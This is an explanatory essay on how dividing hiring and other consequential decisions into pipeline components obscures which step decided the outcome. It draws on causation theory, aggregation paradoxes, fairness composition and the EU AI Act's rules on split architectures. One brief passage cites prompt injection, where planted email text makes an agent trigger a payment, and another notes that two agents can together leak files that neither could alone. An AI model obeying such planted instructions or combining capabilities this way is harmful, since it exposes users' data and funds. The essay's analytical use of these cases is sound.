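# How splitting a decision into small tasks hides influence in AI pipelines

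## What does it mean for one step to decide an outcome?

A consequential decision seriously affects a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a benefit or medical care. Organisations usually make these decisions in stages, with software or staff handling each stage and passing the result along, so no single stage produces the final answer alone. Lawyers, regulators and engineers all have reasons to ask which stage decided the outcome, and the answer depends a good deal on what "decided" means.

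Suppose a company is hiring warehouse supervisors and 1,000 people apply. A parsing program turns each CV into fields such as employers, dates and qualifications. A ranker scores the fields and keeps the top 20 applicants. A summariser, which is a language model, writes a page on each of the 20. A manager reads the 20 pages and picks five people to interview. Of the 995 people who get no interview, 980 (98.5%) had been rejected before the manager read anything. Yet the sellers of these tools could fairly describe each tool as clerical, because the tools copy, sort and condense information while the manager decides whom to interview.

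The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. *From Models to Systems* (2024), a paper on fairness in recommender systems, describes résumé filtering as a series of cuts that stops when the pool reaches the desired size. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that both the scores and the reasons for them were hard to explain, and that the platforms presented algorithmic assessment as the default. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports this result from a survey of 2,832 job seekers by Greenhouse, a recruitment software firm.

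A *pipeline* is a sequence or network of models, tools and people whose combined output settles a decision or completes a task. The word comes from research on algorithmic fairness. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) used it for compound decisions in general. Its example was hiring, where an employer first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. A *component* is one model, tool or person in the pipeline, together with its subtask. *Decomposition* means dividing a task into subtasks that different components can do separately, then recombining the results. The *decomposer* is whoever or whatever determines the subtasks, which component does each one, and how the results combine. In the warehouse example, that could be a head of recruitment, or a vendor's default settings that nobody at the company changed.

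Testers can examine a pipeline in two ways. A *component-level check* examines one component in isolation, for example to see whether the parser copies dates correctly. A *whole-pipeline assessment* examines the joint output or purpose of all the components, for example to see which five of the 1,000 applicants got interviews and whether a careful reader of all the CVs would have chosen a similar five.

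People who call a step "decisive" may mean any of four things. The first is that the step was a but-for cause, so this outcome would not have happened without it. The second is that the step could have changed the outcome in some possible case, even if it did not in this one. The third is that it determined which options reached the next step. The fourth refers to the choice of how to split the task and recombine the results, which is not a step in the pipeline.

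### The but-for test

In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) described a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. Courts use the same idea. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who fired gay and transgender workers, the U.S. Supreme Court majority stated it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

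An applicant called Ines has seven years' experience, but the parser put a date in the wrong field and the ranker scored her as if she had two. She came 24th, and the manager received only the top 20 pages. The manager would have interviewed Ines if her page had been among them. Ines would therefore have got an interview if the parser had placed the date correctly, or if the ranker had passed her on despite the error. By that test, the parser and the ranker are both but-for causes of her rejection. The manager is not, because nothing she could have done with the 20 pages she received would have helped Ines.

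Ruth came ninth. The summariser left her forklift licence off her page, and the manager, who wanted a licence holder, passed her over. The but-for causes are the summariser and the manager. An outcome can have more than one but-for cause. The U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of a crash in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, and notes that an employer cannot escape liability just by pointing to another factor that contributed.

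Ruth's case is easy to judge because one missing fact did the damage. If her page had only been lukewarm, it would be much harder to tell whether it decided the outcome. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that advice can contribute to a decision even when no one can show that the person would have decided differently without it. A manager with 20 pages to read before lunch may not know whether one warmer adjective would have changed the decision.

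The test is also harder to apply to software, because the outcome can change even when an investigator changes nothing. Privacy International found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Lewis later proposed a version of the test for causes that work by chance. In this version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an outcome depends on an event if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. Suppose the ranker drops Ines in 90 runs out of 100 with the wrong date and in 20 out of 100 with the right one. The parser's error then counts as a cause of her being dropped, even though she might have been dropped without it.

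### When two filters agree

Tomas came 700th, so the manager never saw his page. He also has no forklift licence, which she requires. If the ranker had placed him high enough for her to see his page, she would have rejected him, and if she had only dropped the requirement, she still wouldn't have seen it. Since neither change alone would have altered the outcome, neither the ranker nor the manager caused his rejection by the but-for test, even though the pipeline did reject him.

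Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two huntsmen independently shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot would have been enough to kill, so under the but-for test neither huntsman caused the death. A chain of filters produces many such cases. An applicant has to pass every stage to get an interview, so for the five who succeed, every stage's approval was a but-for cause. But one failure is enough for a rejection, and a weak applicant would usually fail several stages, in which case no single stage was a but-for cause of the rejection.

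This also limits what the 98.5% can show. It is the share of rejections that were final before the manager looked, not the share that would have gone the other way without the ranker. That second share may be tiny, because if the manager had read all 1,000 CVs and still picked five, at most five of the 980 could have got an interview. But if we take one applicant at a time and ask whether the manager would have chosen that person from a list of 20, perhaps 60 of the 980 would qualify, each displacing somebody else. Both are fair readings of "without the ranker". In *Causation*, the legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) criticise this looseness in counterfactual tests. They ask how fast a driver would have been going if he had not been speeding, or whether he would have been playing golf instead.

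They also distinguish two kinds of overdetermination. In the *duplicative* kind, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In the *preemptive* kind, the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives. Filters in a row, as in Tomas's case, are preemptive. Two rankers running side by side would be duplicative if a person had to pass both and failed both. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts hold both culpable parties liable in duplicative cases, but only the first actor in preemptive ones.

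Several people have tried to repair the but-for test so that it gives these verdicts. Lewis's own repair was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Two assassins take aim, and the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would otherwise have fired. But it does depend on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has stood down, and the bullet depends on the aim. This works for the assassins but not for Tomas. The middle link in his case would be his absence from the manager's list, and his rejection does not depend on that, because the manager is a back-up filter still in place and would have rejected him even if his page had been on the list. Lewis (2004) began *Causation as Influence* by conceding that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down.

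Another repair describes the outcome more finely. The ranker rejected Tomas on Monday because of his score; without the ranker, he would have met a different rejection, from a person on Thursday. Wright and Puppe object that this could turn anything into a cause, even the hat the victim was wearing, if it is added to the description. The finer description also doesn't tell Tomas why he has no interview, which is what he wants to know. A third repair removes both filters, the ranker's cut and the licence rule, together. If he would then have got an interview, the pair is a but-for cause. But the group can also include irrelevant items, since removing the two filters along with the summariser's choice of font would change the outcome too.

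Wright and Puppe prefer a different test, an earlier form of which the jurists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré also favoured. Under this test, which Wright abbreviates as "NESS", a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. For Tomas, one such set contains his low score, the rule that only the top 20 go on, and the rule that the manager interviews only from that list. All three were in place, and the set is not sufficient without the score. The manager's licence requirement belongs to a different set, which also includes her reading his page, and she never read it. So the ranker's score is a cause and the manager's requirement is not. If there had been two rankers side by side, both would count as causes.

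I think this test handles filters better than the but-for test does, but it has a drawback. The older version of *Causation in the Law* reports the objection that such a test needs reliable generalisations about what follows from what, and that human decisions do not conform to settled patterns. An engineer can state the rule the ranker uses to cut the list, but nobody can write down the rule a manager uses to pick five people out of 20.

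Larger pipelines also make it harder to say what counts as a cause, because each component may contribute very little. The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*, which concerned insurance for businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The policies covered losses that followed cases of disease within, say, 25 miles, and the insurers argued that the government would have imposed its restrictions anyway because of all the cases elsewhere. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt (2021) rejected the argument. They held that an event that combines with very many others can be a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself, and that under these policies each case of illness was a separate and equally effective cause. They based that conclusion on what the parties had agreed to insure, so it does not automatically apply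 to hiring or lending.

### Tipping other cases, fixing options, choosing the split

A component that made no difference to Tomas may still make a difference to someone very like him, and this is the second meaning of "decisive". If Tomas had a licence and the same score, the ranker's cut would keep him from getting an interview. Lewis has a useful account of something close to this. He says that I control an outcome if, over a fairly wide range of alternatives, the outcome depends on what I do and what I do depends on which outcome I want. The manager has that kind of control over 20 people. The parser can change who gets hired, as it did with Ines, but its output does not depend on anyone's wishes about whom to hire, so it has influence without control. If the manager is free to call for all 1,000 CVs but never does, her power over the other 980 cases is only theoretical.

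Fixing the options is a different kind of influence because it does not depend on whether the excluded person would have succeeded. The manager can draw up 15,504 different lists of five from 20 names, but she could have drawn up about 8.25 trillion from 1,000. The ranker removed all the other lists, and with them any chance that Tomas or Ines would be chosen. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) distinguish pipelines from other repeated decisions on this basis, since people drop out along the way and a later stage may judge those who remain against one another. In their example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer, so whoever picked the team also chose who would compete for the promotion. The summariser has a narrower power, because it cannot add or remove names but does fix what the manager knows about each one.

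The decomposer chose the number 20. Had it been 200, the ranker would have closed 800 of the 995 cases, or about 80%, with no change in how the ranker scores anyone. The decomposer also chose the rule for combining results, and that rule alone can change which components count as but-for causes. Suppose two filters each pass or fail an applicant:

| Results of the two filters | But-for cause if an applicant must pass both | But-for cause if passing either is enough |
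|---|---|---|
| Both fail the applicant | Neither (applicant is out) | Both (applicant is out) |
| One passes, one fails | The fail (applicant is out) | The pass (applicant is in) |
| Both pass the applicant | Both (applicant is in) | Neither (applicant is in) |

In the top row, the filters treat the person the same way under both rules, and the result is the same. But both filters are but-for causes under one rule and neither is under the other, which you can't tell by inspecting the filters.

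### Influence, responsibility and accountability

The intuition that the manager decides is still strong. Hart and Honoré argued that when people look for a cause, they look for an unusual event or somebody's deliberate act. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both principles in experimental psychology. The manager makes the only visible choice in the pipeline, while the tools run as they do every day. Under a related legal doctrine, a later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists strict conditions for this. Among other things, the later actor must contribute causally to the harm, be highly culpable, and act from motives that the earlier party did not supply. The manager does not meet these conditions, because the manager did nothing for the 980 and the summariser supplied the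 reason in Ruth's case.

"Who decided?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions. Causal influence concerns what changed the outcome, or would have changed it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit for it. Legal accountability concerns who must answer for it to a court or regulator. The answers can differ, as when an employer is liable for a wrong that only an employee committed. Modern law places liability on people and on bodies such as companies and states, so a ranker can influence an outcome but cannot be liable for it. Wright and Puppe would use causal words only for the first, factual question. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt doubted that anyone can separate the questions so cleanly, because in their view whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause depends on why somebody is asking.

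If one recruiter had read all 1,000 CVs and picked the same five people, all 995 rejections would trace back to that recruiter. When the work is split four ways, the power to exclude those 995 people is just as great. But the ranker can score its fields exactly as designed and still drop Ines because of a date error it didn't make, and a but-for test on each filter in turn finds no cause for Tomas's rejection. Tests of single components may therefore miss influence that the pipeline as a whole still has.

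## How can every step pass its own test while the whole fails?

Ines lost her interview because the parser made a mistake, and a good test of the parser would have caught it. But a pipeline can also reach a bad result when every component meets its own specification. Two components may do harm only in combination. Small effects may multiply from stage to stage, or add up until they cross a threshold. Sometimes the way the question was divided determines the answer, and sometimes a component does its subtask well with no information about what the subtask is for.

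### Harm that exists only in combination

Suppose a pipeline tosses two fair coins, A and B, for each applicant and rejects the applicant if the coins land differently. An auditor who sees only coin A learns nothing about who is rejected, because the rejection rate is 50% whether A lands heads or tails. The same is true of coin B, but an auditor who sees both coins can predict every result. In information theory, one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Each coin alone carries 0 bits about the outcome, and the two together carry 1 bit.

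*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) calls this synergy, meaning information available only from two sources considered together. Synergy may not show up at all in the records of single components. Suppose a second pipeline ignores both coins and rejects people on the toss of a third. The separate records of coins A and B look the same in both pipelines, even though those two coins determine who is rejected only in the first.

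Turning over either coin while leaving the other alone always reverses the outcome, so each coin passes the but-for test as a cause of every rejection. An auditor who changes one component's output in the running pipeline will therefore find an influence that the component's records don't show. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome when both are fair, but if B lands heads 90% of the time, A alone carries about 0.53 bits, while B alone still carries none. If the pipeline instead rejects people whenever three fair coins show an odd number of heads, even the records of any two coins together reveal nothing about the outcome.

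AI agents' capabilities can combine in a similar way. Say one agent can read patients' files and another can post to a public website. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone, if some capability requires two others at once. Spera has a provisional patent on a method for checking such systems, and acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. The condition that makes such failures possible was therefore common in these runs, but the figure does not measure how often failures occurred.

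*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that software engineers call this problem feature interaction. Its examples from AI include prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads. A tool that reads incoming email can do little damage by itself, but if the same system can also send payments, a stranger's email may be able to trigger one.

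The order of components can matter too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that when language models judge a case one after another, changing their order can dramatically change the result, and early judgements spread whether or not they are correct. Testing each model on the case without any earlier verdicts cannot reveal this. The paper also calls the arrangement of models the primary determinant of safety. This is a much stronger claim, because the arrangement can matter a great deal without mattering more than the models' quality.

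### Small gaps that multiply

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, X and Y, enter a pipeline with four stages. At every stage, 80% of the remaining members of group X pass, and 72% of those from group Y. Y's pass rate at each stage is then 90% of X's, well above the 80% that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

| After stage | Group X remaining | Group Y remaining | Y's overall rate as a share of X's |
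|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 2 | 640 | 518 | 81% |
| 3 | 512 | 373 | 73% |
| 4 | 410 | 269 | 66% |

The pipeline falls below the benchmark at the third stage and finishes at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To finish at 80%, four equal stages would each need a ratio of about 94.6%. Four stages that each just met the 80% benchmark would finish at 41%.

This multiplication works only if each stage's rate is measured on the people who reach that stage. Testers often run each component on a standard sample instead, so pipelines with the same four test results can have very different final ratios. If all four filters check for the same licence, anyone who passes the first will pass the rest, and the final ratio stays at 90%. If the filters remove people for unrelated reasons, it drops to 66%.

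Component tests can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. If Y's pass rate were 75% of X's at the first stage, that stage would fail the benchmark, but if Y's rate were 120% of X's at the second stage, the ratio for the whole pipeline would be 90%. The people removed at the first stage would gain nothing from this. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) warn in *Fairness Under Composition* that testing components without understanding the whole system is not a safe basis for concluding that the system is fair or unfair.

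### Contributions too small to notice

Effects can also add up. An applicant deserves a score of 71, and the pipeline rejects anyone below 70. Ten data-cleaning steps each take off 0.15 points, well within the half-point error that the testers allow. The applicant ends up with 69.5 and is rejected. Correcting any one step would raise the score only to 69.65, so no step is a but-for cause of the rejection. But all ten are causes under the NESS test from the previous section, because any seven of them, and no fewer, are enough to bring the score below 70.

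Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a case with this structure, Derek Parfit's harmless torturers. As McMahan (2021) retells it, each of a thousand people has a button that gives each of a thousand victims an imperceptible electric shock. Julia Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* uses a simpler version with one victim and a dial. A thousand torturers each turn the dial up one notch. Nobody could feel the difference between one setting and the next, but by the last setting the victim is in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without his turn.

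Parfit replied that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky objects that a torturer whose notch made no difference can say he was never part of the group that did the harm, and Parfit's principle does not explain why he is mistaken.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that the case is possible. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim says no when the current is off and yes at the top setting. If no single notch changed how he felt, he would still say no at the top. So at least one notch must change how he feels, though the change might be tiny. He might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, or notice the change only by comparing both settings with a third.

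Kagan concludes that all such cases work like buying a chicken from a butcher who orders 25 more for every 25 he sells. If exactly 50 people buy one today, each of them makes a difference, because 49 sales would mean one fewer order. If 67 people buy one, none of them makes a difference. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the order, an average of one chicken per purchase. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew the total would be 67 could buy a chicken without adding to the harm. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects answers like this, which rely on an act's expected consequences. The average depends on the odds being right, and a butcher who routinely threw away spare stock might adjust his orders much less often.

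Nefsky replied to Kagan, also in 2011, that some changes may have no sharp boundary. When a village overfishes its lake, there may be no particular fish whose removal ends the population's ability to recover. The same may be true of pain. A victim asked a yes-or-no question about his pain has to change his answer at some point, but the new answer may reflect his choice of words rather than a change in what he feels. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) finds that the leading theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, as Kagan says. But the threshold may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may not matter.

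A software cut-off is easier to analyze than pain because 70 points is an exact line. Suppose the company scores a large pool of applicants, with 200 applicants per point near the cut-off. A step that takes off 0.15 points then pushes about 30 people below the line, and ten such steps together push out about 300. A tester who checks only the size of the error on one score sees nothing worth fixing, but counting rejections across the whole pool can reveal the 30. The manager's impression of a lukewarm page is more like the victim's pain. Twenty slightly unenthusiastic adjectives might cost someone an interview, and there may be no fact about which adjective was responsible.

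Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, suggests that an act can help determine an outcome without changing the outcome on its own. That seems true of each of the ten data-cleaning steps.

### When the split settles the answer

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

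| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on liability directly, but loses if the court votes on p and q and then applies the law to the results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, which each would support only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so a vote on the conditions would approve the purchase. But all three employees oppose it, because each rejects a different condition.

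When several models or people review one applicant, the decomposer can pool their answers on each criterion and combine the results, or ask each reviewer for an overall verdict and pool those. This choice can decide who gets an interview even if every reviewer is careful and every count is correct. When an applicant must meet every criterion, pooling by criterion accepts everyone whom the overall vote would accept, and sometimes others too. This is because a majority for the applicant overall guarantees a majority on each criterion, but each criterion can have a majority without most reviewers approving the applicant overall. An employer that wanted fewer interviews could therefore switch to the overall vote without changing any reviewer's judgement.

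List and Pettit prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge some connected statements, including p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". Each person's judgements are *complete* (accepting every statement or its denial), *consistent* (never accepting both) and *deductively closed* (accepting whatever follows from the statements accepted). No method can always give the group judgements with those same qualities while also meeting three conditions:

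- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of such personal judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The example of the three judges shows why. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the court must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a statement it did not accept. The full proof extends this to larger groups and uses a tied vote for groups with an even number of members.

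A group can escape only by giving something up:

| What the group gives up | What it does instead | Result for the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Relies on members' views lining up | No help, because their views do not line up |
| Anonymity | Lets one member decide | Liable under Judge 1, not liable under the others |
| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and derives the conclusion | Liable |
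| Completeness | Accepts only what more than two-thirds support | No finding on any of the three questions |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Keeps every majority result | Valid contract and breach, but no liability |

List and Pettit find the last option unattractive, since such judgements could hardly guide action. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, works out the option in the first row. It applies when the members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. If their number is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgements are consistent. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but nothing guarantees it. Voting on premises works for any set of views, but people may disagree about which statements are the premises,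 and whoever resolves that disagreement may also determine the outcome of the case.

### Subtasks without a purpose attached

A company might ask a mapping tool to sort 1,000 job applicants by their distance from its warehouse. It could use the list to plan a shuttle bus or to reject everyone from a poor district across town. The request, the addresses and the correct output are the same in both cases, so no test of the mapping tool alone can distinguish them. A person reading the request couldn't distinguish them either. If one in 100 companies that make this request wants to exclude people, and they all word it the same way, the reader can only infer a 1% chance of that purpose. The next step reveals the purpose, for example if it drops the farther half of the list. People hide harmful projects in the same way, by splitting them into requests that look harmless.

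This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Suppose the summariser was told to write a page on each applicant, but not that the manager wanted someone with a forklift licence. A page that left out Ruth's licence would be a decent summary for most readers, and a tester could fault it only if they knew how this manager would use it. Giving the summariser the job requirements would fix that. More context would help less with the mapping tool, because a company that intends to exclude people can claim to be planning a bus route.

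### When checking the parts is enough

Component-level checks are still enough when the property people want from the whole follows from properties they have checked in the parts. For example, if each of Spera's capabilities needed only one other, two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone, so checking each agent would be enough.

Software engineers can make this kind of inference work with a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, they write down what it may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output. They show that each component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and that each guarantee supplies what the next component assumes. The parser could guarantee that every date is either in the right field or flagged as doubtful. The ranker could assume this and guarantee that any applicant with a flagged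 date is sent to a person. Together, these guarantees would rule out what happened to Ines without anyone having to test every possible CV on the two components together.

The method covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, so these guarantees don't show whether the pipeline favours one group. Guarantees about a language model's output also rarely hold in every case, but approximate ones can still be useful. If each of four components breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of the cases that enter the pipeline, at most 4% of those cases will involve a broken guarantee, whether or not the failures overlap.

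Whether it is enough to check each part separately can depend on how the parts are combined. Dwork and Ilvento use a definition of fairness that requires people who are similar for a task to have similar chances in it. Suppose Ana and Bea are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advert half the time. A seller of household goods bids for Ana 60% of the time and for Bea 20%, because Ana buys more of what it sells. Both advertisers are fair by this definition. If the web page has room for both adverts and the advertisers bid independently, Ana and Bea each see the job advert half the time, so checking each advertiser separately is enough.

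Now suppose there is room for only one advert, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Ana sees the job advert only when the seller does not bid and the employer does, which is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of the time. Bea sees it 0.8 × 0.5, or 40% of the time. She is now twice as likely as Ana to see an advert for a job they are equally qualified for, although neither advertiser has changed how it bids. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, some pair of fair classifiers will fail in this way whatever the tie-breaking rule.

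As a remedy, they suggest drawing lots for the space before anyone bids. If each advertiser wins the draw half the time and then bids as before, Ana and Bea each see the job advert 25% of the time. The space will sometimes stay empty, but checking each advertiser separately is enough again.

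## When does European law count a component as influencing a decision?

Regulators overseeing AI in hiring or lending must choose whether to examine each tool separately or all of them together. Two European laws raise this question. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on "high-risk" AI systems but exempts those that do not *materially influence* the outcome of a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's highest court has had to rule on whether a score itself counts as such a decision when someone else acts on it. Under either law, a company that splits a decision into small steps can argue that each step is too minor to count.

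### The exemption and its four conditions

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system, called the *deployer*, has fewer duties.

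A listed system escapes the high-risk rules under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, describes the exempt systems as having no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each condition:

| Condition | Example of an exempt use | Example of a use outside the condition |
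|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing finished benefit checks with earlier ones, for an official to review | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
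| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to do in a particular case |

A procedural task can happen during an assessment, while a preparatory one has to come before it. The third condition allows a larger role, because an official may change a finished decision after seeing the system's findings. But the official must first complete the assessment without the system, then review the differences properly.

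Having a person in the loop does not take a system off the Annex III list. The Commission adds that requiring human involvement is not enough to qualify for the exemption. A provider can only use the person's role as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

The draft gives conflicting guidance on a system that literally satisfies a condition but still settles outcomes. The Commission says that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, but also that they must be interpreted narrowly and in light of the rule about material influence. A provider could rely on the first statement and a regulator on the second.

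Meeting a condition does not help a system that profiles people. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Whether sorting people by age or height counts as profiling depends on the purpose. The tool that sorted applicants by distance from the warehouse might be profiling them if the company wanted to predict who would turn up late, but probably not if it wanted to plan a bus route.

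### Reading the hiring pipeline module by module

Suppose one vendor sells the warehouse company its parser, ranker and summariser as separate products, and wants to keep as many as possible outside the high-risk rules. The parser is the easiest to exempt because it turns unstructured text into structured data, which is the first example of a narrow procedural task in recital 53. In its draft, the Commission also exempts a tool that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, so the drafters themselves did not distinguish the two conditions consistently.

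The vendor could argue that the summariser runs before the manager's assessment begins and doesn't recommend anyone. The rule that keeps the top 20 might not count as AI. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and a line of ordinary code that keeps the first 20 rows of a list doesn't do that.

The ranker is a much harder case, because it scores people on how well they would do a job. The Commission treats a very similar matching tool, which labels candidates "high fit" or names the top five, as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. But the vendor could split the ranker too. One tool might tag the skills mentioned in each CV, a second might mark which tags also appear in the job description, and a spreadsheet could count the marks. The vendor would call the first tool a classifier and the second a text comparison, and would say the spreadsheet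 is not AI. The count would still rank the 1,000 applicants, and the manager would still get the top 20.

Under the Commission's draft, a tool that assesses how well a candidate's profile matches a job description is high-risk even on its own. A tagging tool is a less clear case, because the Commission would exempt one that sorts degrees into standard categories without giving them any evaluative weight.

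A module-by-module reading would also put the duties on the wrong provider in Ines's case. The parser misplaced her date, but the ranker's provider, not the parser's, would have to meet the Act's accuracy standard.

### Assessing the modules together

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission would treat several AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single AI system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It would assess such "split architectures" as a whole, expressly to stop companies from avoiding the rules through system design. A module that qualified for an exemption on its own would lose it if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. Paragraph 90 repeats the point for a module that performs a narrow procedural task.

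There is a way out for some modules. A procedural or preparatory function that is linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A module has to pass both parts of this test. The vendor's products, together with a tool that books interviews, might come out as follows:

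| Component | On its own | In the warehouse pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Probably exempt | Not exempt, because its fields feed the ranker |
| Ranker | High-risk | High-risk |
| Summariser | Doubtful | Not exempt, because the manager chooses from its pages |
| Interview scheduler | Exempt | Exempt, if it only contacts people the manager has chosen |

The parser would fail the second part even if it were separable in an engineer's sense, with its own vendor, contract and price. That is a sensible result for Ines. It also means the same parser can be exempt for one customer and high-risk for another.

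The Commission decides whether a task is preparatory by looking at its role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". Proximity is a poor guide to influence in a chain of filters. The summariser works just before the manager's choice and affects 20 people, while the ranker works one step earlier and eliminates 980. If the company added another tool between the ranker and the manager, the ranker would be further from the final decision but would have just as much influence.

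A task's role is more informative. In paragraph 108, the Commission limits the preparatory condition to outputs that serve as a general input, such as references to legislation. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a decisive role and does not qualify. The summariser has a weak case for meeting this condition, since each page concerns one applicant. The Commission suggests that software displaying an "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the recruitment category, but a summary that omits Ruth's forklift licence alters her history.

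In the draft's section on recruitment, the Commission comes close to calling a step decisive because it fixes the options for the next one. Analysis that influences access to later stages counts as filtering in practice. An evaluation doesn't have to determine who gets the job, as long as it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by producing a shortlist. Nor does the step have to be a but-for cause of the outcome. The ranker is high-risk even though its cut made no difference to Tomas, because the classification depends on what its provider built it to do to applicants in general.

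### Combinations that no provider intended

The rule on split architectures is easier to apply when one vendor designs the whole pipeline than when a customer assembles the parts. Suppose the warehouse company buys three products that resemble exempt examples in the Commission's draft. The first organises CVs in a searchable database, the second checks licences against an official registry and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and the third schedules interviews. The company searches for "forklift" and finds 300 of the 1,000 applicants. It keeps the 150 whose licences the registry confirms, and lets the scheduler give 20 interview slots to whoever replies first.

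Together, the three tools have excluded 980 people, as many as the ranker did, although none of them has scored anyone and every output may be correct. Their joint outputs influence individual decisions, so on the wording of paragraph 75 the three products should count as one high-risk system. But the Act classifies systems by intended purpose, and none of the three providers intended this combined use.

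The company that assembled the pipeline is therefore the natural candidate to assess it, and the Act might give it that job in two ways. First, under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. The Commission exempted the registry checker on the understanding that staff would follow up any problems by hand, so a company that turns "not confirmed" into an automatic rejection has arguably changed the tool's purpose. It is less clear that a company changes a product's purpose if it uses each product as instructed and only connects them. Second, the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. A company that connects three products may have developed a new system, though the Act does not specify how much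 connecting that takes. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility along the supply chain.

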